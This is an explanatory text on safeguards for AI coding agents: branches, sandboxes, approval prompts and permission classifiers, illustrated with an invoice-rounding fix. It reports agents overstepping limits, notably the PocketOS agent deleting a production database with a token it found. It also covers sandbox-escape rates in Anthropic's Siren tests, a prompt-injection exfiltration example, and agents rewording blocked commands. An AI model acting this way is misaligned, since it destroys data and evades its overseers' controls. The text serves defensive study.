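People do better when a test has already exposed the fault. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in correct AI code and gave it to introductory programming students with a warning and the failing test. The students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt with these bugs than with faults caused by their own unclear prompts. The study measured repair, so it doesn't show how many students would have spotted the bugs unaided.

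### How useful AI review comments are

Agents also give advice by commenting on pull requests. Estimates of how useful these comments are differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied about 54,700 AI comments in public Python projects and counted how many discussions someone had marked as resolved. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) looked only at comments that proposed specific code, and counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to it. By that measure, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones.

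Marking a discussion as resolved doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem, as *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out. Developers also sometimes accept advice without marking the discussion as resolved, as they had in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. The adoption rate leaves out comments that lead a developer to fix the problem another way, which happened with 24% of the unadopted AI suggestions that Zhong and colleagues sampled. Another 28.7% of that sample were incorrect. The true share of useful comments probably lies between the resolution rate and the adoption rate.

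Developers like the tools but don't fully trust them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made it worse. But 54% said that, at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues, and 46% worried as often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. People who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

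Whether a review agent is advisory depends on how the team sets it up. If a reviewer runs the agent and chooses which comments to post, as 46% of respondents did, it only advises. The 23% who let it post comments automatically have allowed it to write to a shared record. An agent that comments on every new pull request without anyone starting it belongs to controlled automation.

A comment has even more force if the repository blocks merges while any discussion is open. The agent can then hold up a correct change just by commenting on it, and given the share of incorrect suggestions that Zhong and colleagues found, this would probably happen regularly. To keep the comments advisory, the team can exempt them from the merge rule. If it wants some comments to block merges, it should specify which categories do and who may overrule the agent.

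### Checking the invoice fix

A review agent could easily miss the invoice fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in code and asked AI models to review it. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. When the code broke a business convention that nobody could infer from the code, such as how to calculate a tax, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. For one interest-rate function, the model raised an issue other than the planted bug in all five runs and declared the faulty calculation correct.

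Rounding the tax on each line is also valid code and is wrong only because of the company's rule. The repository contains an old test that expects the faulty 66 cents, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the program works as intended.

The developer therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the agent. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when they decide before seeing its recommendation, and that explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance. So the developer first asks the finance team for the rounding rule and works out two results by hand. At a 20% tax rate, three items at $1.12 should give 67 cents in tax, and three at $1.13 should give 68 cents, because 20% of $3.39 is 67.8 cents. The old program charges 69 cents for the second purchase.

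The developer waits until then to ask for a patch and a test plan. Suppose the proposed patch adds up the invoice first, as it should, but drops the fraction of a cent instead of rounding it. It turns 67.2 into 67 and passes the check based on the original complaint, but it also turns 67.8 into 67 and fails the other check. The developer reports the failure, and the agent proposes a patch that rounds correctly. The developer reads it, applies it, replaces the old test with the two new ones and runs them. The developer then commits the change under their own name, with a note that an agent drafted it and finance confirmed the rule.

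## Work in isolated branches and sandboxes

At this stage the agent edits files and runs commands itself, and a person decides afterwards whether to keep the result. Until then, a separate branch keeps the agent's edits out of the main version of the code, and a sandbox limits the harm the running agent can do to anything else.

A branch isolates an agent's code changes, but not the effects of running the code. For example, an agent might fix the rounding error on its own branch, on a developer's laptop, and then run the company's tests. If the test settings happen to contain the password of the real invoice database, the tests could write made-up invoices into live data. Deleting the branch would not remove those invoices.

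A sandbox alone doesn't protect the main version of the code from mistakes. An agent that can't reach anything outside its own machine can still write a wrong tax formula. If it could also push that formula straight into the main version, the next deployment would deliver the error to customers.

### How a repository protects the main version

Working in a separate branch doesn't by itself protect the main version, because anyone with general write access can usually push (upload commits) to the main version directly. Hosting services such as GitHub let administrators protect a branch by setting rules for it, such as requiring every change to come through a pull request with one approval and passing tests. The server then rejects any push that breaks the rules. Because the check runs on the server, an agent can't turn it off from its own machine unless it has an administrator's credential.

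Restricting the agent's push rights is a separate safeguard. Colleagues' unfinished work usually sits on unprotected branches, which an agent with general write access could overwrite. If the agent can push only to its own branch, the worst it can do to the repository is put bad code on that branch.

### How a sandbox limits a running agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits an agent's risk into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. A sandbox caps the damage without depending on the model to behave well.

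The cleanest sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, which the platform creates for one task, loads with a copy of the repository and deletes afterwards. It starts without the developer's saved passwords, browser sessions or other projects, so the agent can't find them there. Deleting the machine also removes anything harmful the agent installed, but not anything the agent has already sent elsewhere.

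On a developer's own computer, the operating system has to enforce the limits. *Local sandboxing for GitHub Copilot now generally available* (GitHub, 2026) describes such a sandbox for Windows, macOS and Linux. The sandbox can restrict which folders the agent's commands may read or change, whether they can reach the internet or the local network, and whether they can use the developer's GitHub credentials. A company can require it and set limits that developers can't weaken. The limits cover the agent's tools but not the model, so text the agent has read can still go to the model's provider.

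According to *Local sandboxing in the GitHub Copilot app*, by GitHub (2026), the app's sandbox is off by default. If the operating system can't enforce the requested limits, the agent's command line stops with an error instead of running without them. This is safer, because a developer who believes the agent is sandboxed will probably let it do more than one who knows it isn't.

Most agents need some network access, if only to download software packages. The usual solution is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks the rest. An allowlist checks where a message goes but usually not what is in it, so an agent could still post confidential text to a permitted site. An allowlist therefore works best when the agent can't read confidential text.

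For agents, narrowing a credential's scope (what it gives access to) matters more than shortening its lifetime (how long it works). A short lifetime helps against a password that leaks and turns up months later. It helps much less against an agent's mistake, because an agent can delete a database in seconds, and even a ten-minute token gives it enough time.

### GitHub's rules for its background agent

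GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent, works in the background after someone gives it a task. GitHub describes the agent's restrictions in *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent*.

Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. In a public repository, where strangers can comment, this blocks the most obvious route for prompt injection. GitHub also removes hidden text, which a model would read but a person would not see. Filtering reduces the risk, but a developer can still paste a stranger's visible instructions into a task.

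The agent can access only the repository it is working in, according to *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, published by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. It doesn't receive the passwords and tokens that the organisation stores for its other automated jobs unless someone adds them to the agent's own environment. That environment runs behind a firewall on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. By default, the agent can reach the GitHub addresses it needs and a recommended list of sites for downloading packages. If the firewall blocks a request to any other address, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where reviewers can see it.

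The agent may push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name begins with "copilot/". But if someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch, which may contain a colleague's work. Microsoft's page gives only the "copilot/" rule, so a team relying on that page would miss this exception. The repository's branch protections also apply to the agent.

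Before it finishes, the agent checks its own code for security faults, hardcoded passwords, and new packages with malware or serious known vulnerabilities. A second Copilot tool reviews the result. These checks, which administrators can switch off, wouldn't catch the invoice company's rounding fault because it is not a security problem.

The agent then leaves a draft pull request, which it can't mark as ready for review, approve or merge. The person who requested the work can't approve it either. Without that rule, one developer could request a change and approve it alone, because the commits name Copilot as author and the developer only as co-author. The rule matters mainly in repositories that require an approval before merging.

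The agent can run tests inside its own environment as it works. The repository's "workflows", the automated jobs that normally test every pull request, may hold secrets, so by default they wait until someone with write access has looked at the code and clicked a button to start them. If they started automatically, code that no one had read could run with passwords that the sandbox had kept from the agent. GitHub advises reviewers to check any change to the workflow files especially carefully.

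This wait slows the work, since nobody learns whether the full tests pass until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval. Skipping it is reasonable when the workflows hold no secrets and can't reach anything important. If the workflows can deploy the program, skipping approval would remove much of the sandbox's protection.

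Settings like these also change. In August 2026, GitHub announced that the cloud agent and Copilot Chat on its website and mobile app would come under a single policy (*Upcoming changes to GitHub Copilot policies and billing*, 2026). A company that had allowed the chat tool but not the cloud agent should check what the combined policy permits. Otherwise, its developers could move from advisory use to isolated work without anyone deciding to allow it.

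### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The date and the staging task come from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, which summarises press reports.

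Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a command to delete the volume, or storage disk, that held the production database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's system carried out the command immediately and offered no way to undo it, although the same deletion on Railway's website would have been delayed by 48 hours.

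Other details come only from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane says that the company created the token only to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned it that the token could also delete data, and that the deletion required no confirmation. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, quotes this account and asks why the company was storing such a token. Abdelwahab accepts part of Crane's complaint, saying that narrower tokens existed but Railway's website didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

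The two sides differ most on the backups. Crane says they were deleted with the volume, quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and says the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway's *Backups* page describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but these help little if one command can delete every copy. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups *look* unavailable on the website, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site for disasters. Railway restored the database from there and says the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and read Railway's post as admitting some of the blame. PocketOS did lose access to its database and backups, but by Railway's account only temporarily.

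Neither account establishes why the agent deleted the database. Abdelwahab says nobody told it to and that it treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Crane's title mentions a written confession, but a model's explanation of an earlier action is also generated text and may not describe its actual cause.

A branch would have made no difference, because the command never passed through the repository. Separating staging from production didn't help either, because the token worked on both. The setup lacked a boundary around the running agent and its credentials. Limiting the agent's file access could have hidden the token, and limiting its network access could have blocked the request to Railway. A token restricted to staging would have failed on the production volume.

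A narrower token would not have fully solved the problem, however. Most of the types Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of the account they give access to: all of it, one workspace, one project or one environment. PocketOS presumably needed to change the domains of its live service. A token for the production environment could do that, but it might well have been able to delete the production volume too. Railway does offer permissions for particular actions, but it designed them for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. When a credential can't be narrowed enough, the practical answer is to keep it off the agent's machine.

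Railway has since made deletions requested by programs wait 48 hours too, and it also delays the deletion of backups. It promotes a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the disk and covers only the projects the user selects. Abdelwahab overstates the connection's safety by claiming that its fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and the new connection doesn't remove old tokens from a developer's files.

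The 48-hour delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had run a command inside a live database that deletes a whole group of tables, and asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the cases "two very different scenarios" because the PocketOS agent had deleted the storage volume itself, which Railway has safeguards for. The invoice company would be in the second customer's position if an agent with a database password emptied the invoice table.

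### How often models go outside a sandbox

To measure how often its newer models cross such a boundary, Anthropic gave them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside, such as credentials or files, in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which is more widely available and has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

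A second test, Siren, measured how often models reached outside the sandbox and, separately, how often they used what was there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 committed this kind of misuse in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Faisal presents the results as reassuring, and they are reassuring about misuse. But if a model merely reads a company's confidential files, that can amount to a leak to the model's provider.

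These rates don't show how often agents leave sandboxes in everyday work, because Anthropic built the weaknesses and the temptation into every scenario and ran the models without the safeguards of its released products. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news article on the test, that Anthropic also hasn't fully worked out why the newer models do better. The improvement fits the claim in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that this model is much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries, but Anthropic is judging its own product in both cases.

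### Written rules and enforced limits

A team can configure the server to reject an agent's pushes to the main branch. This blocks a push even if the agent attempts one, whereas telling the agent never to push there only makes an attempt less likely.

Instructions can still help a lot. In Siren, Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and gave them six rules, one of which was to stop and report when a task needed something they hadn't received. This made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, also lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Developers who write "you have full control of this computer" to stop an agent from asking questions may therefore also make it more likely to reach outside its sandbox.

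Anthropic then combined the written rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check of each command (a form of per-action approval). The models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Unjustified use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". The test can't support this, because every sandbox in it had a deliberate hole. It shows that rules help when a sandbox is faulty, but not that they work better than a sound sandbox. According to 杨, Anthropic itself warns that these measures don't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its weaknesses.

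If written rules reduced boundary crossings to one in every thousand tasks, a company that ran 500 tasks a week would still expect one about every two weeks. That rate may be tolerable if the agent merely opens a file it didn't need, but not if each crossing could delete a database.

Enforced limits work only if someone switches them on and sets them correctly, and they can't enforce rules that depend on what an edit means. A file limit can let the agent edit the tax tests, but it can't allow legitimate corrections while blocking edits that merely make a wrong answer pass. An instruction such as "don't change an expected value without explaining why" at least addresses that problem. It makes sense to have the platform enforce any rule that must never be broken, and to use the prompt for rules that require judgement.

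### The invoice fix on a branch

The rounding fix suits this stage. A developer gives the agent the finance team's rounding rule and the two hand-calculated results from the advisory stage, 67 and 68 cents of tax. In the task description, the developer also tells the agent to change only the tax code and its tests, and to stop and report if it needs anything else.

The agent gets a disposable machine with a copy of the repository and a small database of made-up invoices. It can download packages and push to one new branch. It has no token for the company's cloud provider and no password for the real database.

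The agent corrects the calculation and the outdated tax test, then runs the full test suite. One test unrelated to tax fails because someone configured it years ago to connect to the real invoice database, and the firewall blocks the connection. The agent leaves that test alone and describes the failure in its pull request, which alerts the company to an old fault in its tests. On an ordinary laptop, the test might have passed while writing to live data.

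A second developer reviews the pull request because the first one asked for the work. The reviewer confirms that the agent changed only the tax code and its tests, not the workflow files. The reviewer then fixes the faulty test so that it uses the made-up invoices, and lets the repository's workflows run. They pass, but the agent wrote some of the tests, so the reviewer also compares their expected values with the two results worked out by hand before merging the fix.

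The agent can use the same setup to draft the program that will later correct the stored invoices. It can test the program on a made-up invoice whose tax should change, such as three items at $1.12, and on one whose tax shouldn't, such as three at $1.20, where both methods give 72 cents. But these tests can't show how many real invoices are wrong or which customers have already paid. The agent would need to read live data to find that out, and its permissions at this stage don't allow that.

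## Approval of single actions by people, rules and classifiers

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, but developers often run agents on their own computers without one, and some tasks need access that a sandbox would block. The usual safeguard in these cases is to have a person, a written rule or a second AI model approve or block each action before the agent takes it.

### What makes an approval meaningful

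Suppose the agent working on the invoice program asks to run a script called "check_totals", and the developer clicks "yes". The click protects the company only if the developer understands what the script will do, which the name alone doesn't show. The developer must also be able to refuse, which requires the authority to stop the work and enough time to decide. Patriot crews, who had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, had too little time. Finally, the approval must apply to this specific action. A developer who approved the script when it was reading made-up invoices hasn't approved running it on the real database an hour later, even if the two commands look identical.

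Tools let people reuse an approval, which makes it easy to apply it too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had by June 2026 written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can itself delete files or change a database.

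A long run of approvals may partly reflect fatigue rather than what the person wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

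### "A person approves each action, so the agent is safe"

This argument sounds obvious, but it needs four premises:

1. Every action that could do harm leads to a request.
2. The person reads the request carefully.
3. The request contains enough information to recognise the harm.
4. A person who sees that an action goes too far refuses it.

**Whether harmful actions lead to a request.** Many harmful actions don't trigger an approval request. Allow rules exempt some actions, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while after roughly 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes these figures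 from Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which drew on millions of interactions.

The same experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a switch from approving steps to watching. Watching can work when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it can't stop a command that takes a second, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 coding-agent users for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

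**Whether people read the requests.** Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. A plan describes something the user cares about in ordinary language, while a permission prompt often interrupts other work to show one line of code. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a user who rejects a plan may only want the task done another way.

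In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. However, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected services. Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

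Knowing about the risks wasn't associated with closer review either. Among respondents aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. These respondents may be watching the agent's output instead, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The answers are also self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Still, they give little reason to expect that another security warning would make people review actions more closely.

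Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would fit the invoice company. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

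Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting approval requests on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
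| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last row shows a better result than the one above it, but the difference could still be zero after adjustment. With the best display, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long over each decision as with the short description. At a hundred requests a day, that would mean about 55 minutes of reading, which few developers would keep up, but at five it would take less than three minutes.

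People can understand a request for approval and still allow something that nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve each action allowed 40% of these oversteps, even though the prompts described every action in plain language. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce their trip publicly.

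They seem to have judged the action by whether they minded it rather than whether they had requested it. That is reasonable for one's own travel plans, and one could argue that saying yes authorised the phone call. It is a poor standard for a company's invoice database, where the developer at the keyboard may not be entitled to decide.

### People against a classifier

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands compared with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful.

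The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and people alone caught 6. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
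| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have added very little in this test. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about one in twenty. The share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, and a person would have been asked about every command.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. An agent can easily produce 50 prompts on a long task, so asking a person about every command gives the least protection when the agent takes the most actions.

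The 13.6% may not be the rate for developers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was changing the product's default. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing to lose if it broke. A developer whose own customers' data was at risk would probably check more carefully. The study also recorded only one decision about a dangerous command per tester, so it can't distinguish careless testers from careful ones who happened to miss one.

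People's expectations of danger also affect how often they refuse unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests after seeing only a short description, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two groups saw different requests, but half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, so they had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

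Developers protecting their own systems would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the classifier. So the experiment is decent evidence that people who approve requests routinely catch few dangerous commands. It doesn't show that the classifier beats a person who reads each request carefully, because hardly anyone in the experiment seems to have done that. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side would have stopped in this test, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

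Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. The model found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

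### How the classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier approve actions in place of the user. Each action passes through up to three checks, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An action can run immediately if an allow rule covers it. A built-in list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add their own rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

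Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without further checks, because version control lets the developer review and undo them. On the invoice job, the agent could therefore change the tax calculation without approval. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the decision is to block, it processes the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower reasoning adds little delay overall.

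More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, switching off logs and deploying to production. A company can add rules and list the systems it trusts. By default, the classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted. It also checks that the user has clearly authorized the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

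The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a command approved, and hostile instructions on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans the files and web pages and warns the agent about suspicious text. But without the withheld information, the classifier sometimes can't determine what a command will affect. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job 123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

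Cursor, a competing coding tool, instead lets the classifier in its own checker, Auto-review, search the project and open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that nobody can judge a command to run a script without knowing what the script contains. Opening files should help with a script like "check_totals", but it presumably also exposes the classifier to any hostile text in them.

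The agent can usually keep working after a block. In both tools it receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in the user, or ends the program if no user is present. Without such a limit, an agent could keep rewording a forbidden command until one version got through.

### How often the classifier is wrong

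In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the whole process. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The 17 per cent miss rate represents 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate on actions like these runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also wasn't random. It came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so it leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

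The error rates also depend on whether the slower second stage is used. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to one-twentieth of that rate but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted more risk to avoid interrupting people, which is defensible for ordinary coding. A company that used the same checker near its payment system might prefer fewer misses, even with more false alarms.

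In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Approving one action also doesn't mean approving the next one like it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

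Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether an upload's destination is public. It also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, ran synthetic attacks on the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs found that prompt injection succeeded 0% of the time against three Claude models in auto mode and 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent checker in Codex. But Anthropic's latest models let through only 0.09% of the attacks without any checker, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models and the test reveals little about the classifier.

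### Limits that nobody stated

An independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had a hidden list of what the agent was allowed to change. The agents' permission checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80% in Qwen Code (28 of 35) and 93% in Codex (78 of 84). They also blocked 10% to 37% of allowed actions. The test found no statistical evidence that the checkers could distinguish allowed actions from out-of-scope ones.

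The samples are small, and each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. The decisions were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions, the checker missed 10 of them one time and 16 another.

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment but missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' study, mainly because Anthropic's commands were plainly dangerous, whereas most of Yang and colleagues' actions were wrong only because of a limit that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The hidden list allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything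 the agent had read.

It seems harsh to count all of these as the checkers' mistakes, because a checker can't enforce a rule it wasn't given. But the user who made the request would often know who owned which files. The best argument for keeping a person involved is that people know things that aren't in the agent's record of the work, though this only helps if they are paying attention when it matters.

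Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which files, services or jobs the agent could change. On the same 132 actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers wrongly blocked fewer actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Adding the sentences helped more than any change Yang and colleagues made to the checkers, but they wrote the sentences from the answer key, and a real user would probably leave something out.

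Using a stronger model as the checker gave no such benefit. When Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It therefore missed only 1 of the 24 actions instead of 10, but on another set of 224 permitted actions, the number it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

The invoice company's developer had already limited the agent to the tax code and its tests. That limit helps the agent and also gives the checker something to enforce.

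### Fewer interruptions are not the same as safety

Gomes and McPeak write that Cursor's checker, Auto-review, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had about 40% of actions blocked. To test the classifier, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' work and added invented cases, such as an agent reading secrets or touching production data.

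Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so a low number of interruptions could mean that the checker is accurate or that it is lenient. A company comparing such products should ask how often each checker wrongly allows and wrongly blocks actions like the company's own. It should also ask whether the checker gives the same answer when it judges the same action again. Cursor looked for cases that its classifier allowed six times out of ten and blocked the other four, and treated them as a sign of an unclear policy.

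Many teams now use a classifier by default. Auto-review is the default for new Cursor users. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November, while sessions run by another program or set up for American health-privacy law still started with manual approval. An agent in auto mode on a laptop that holds production credentials fits none of the four stages, because it can reach live systems and no named person approves what it does there.

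### Rules set in advance

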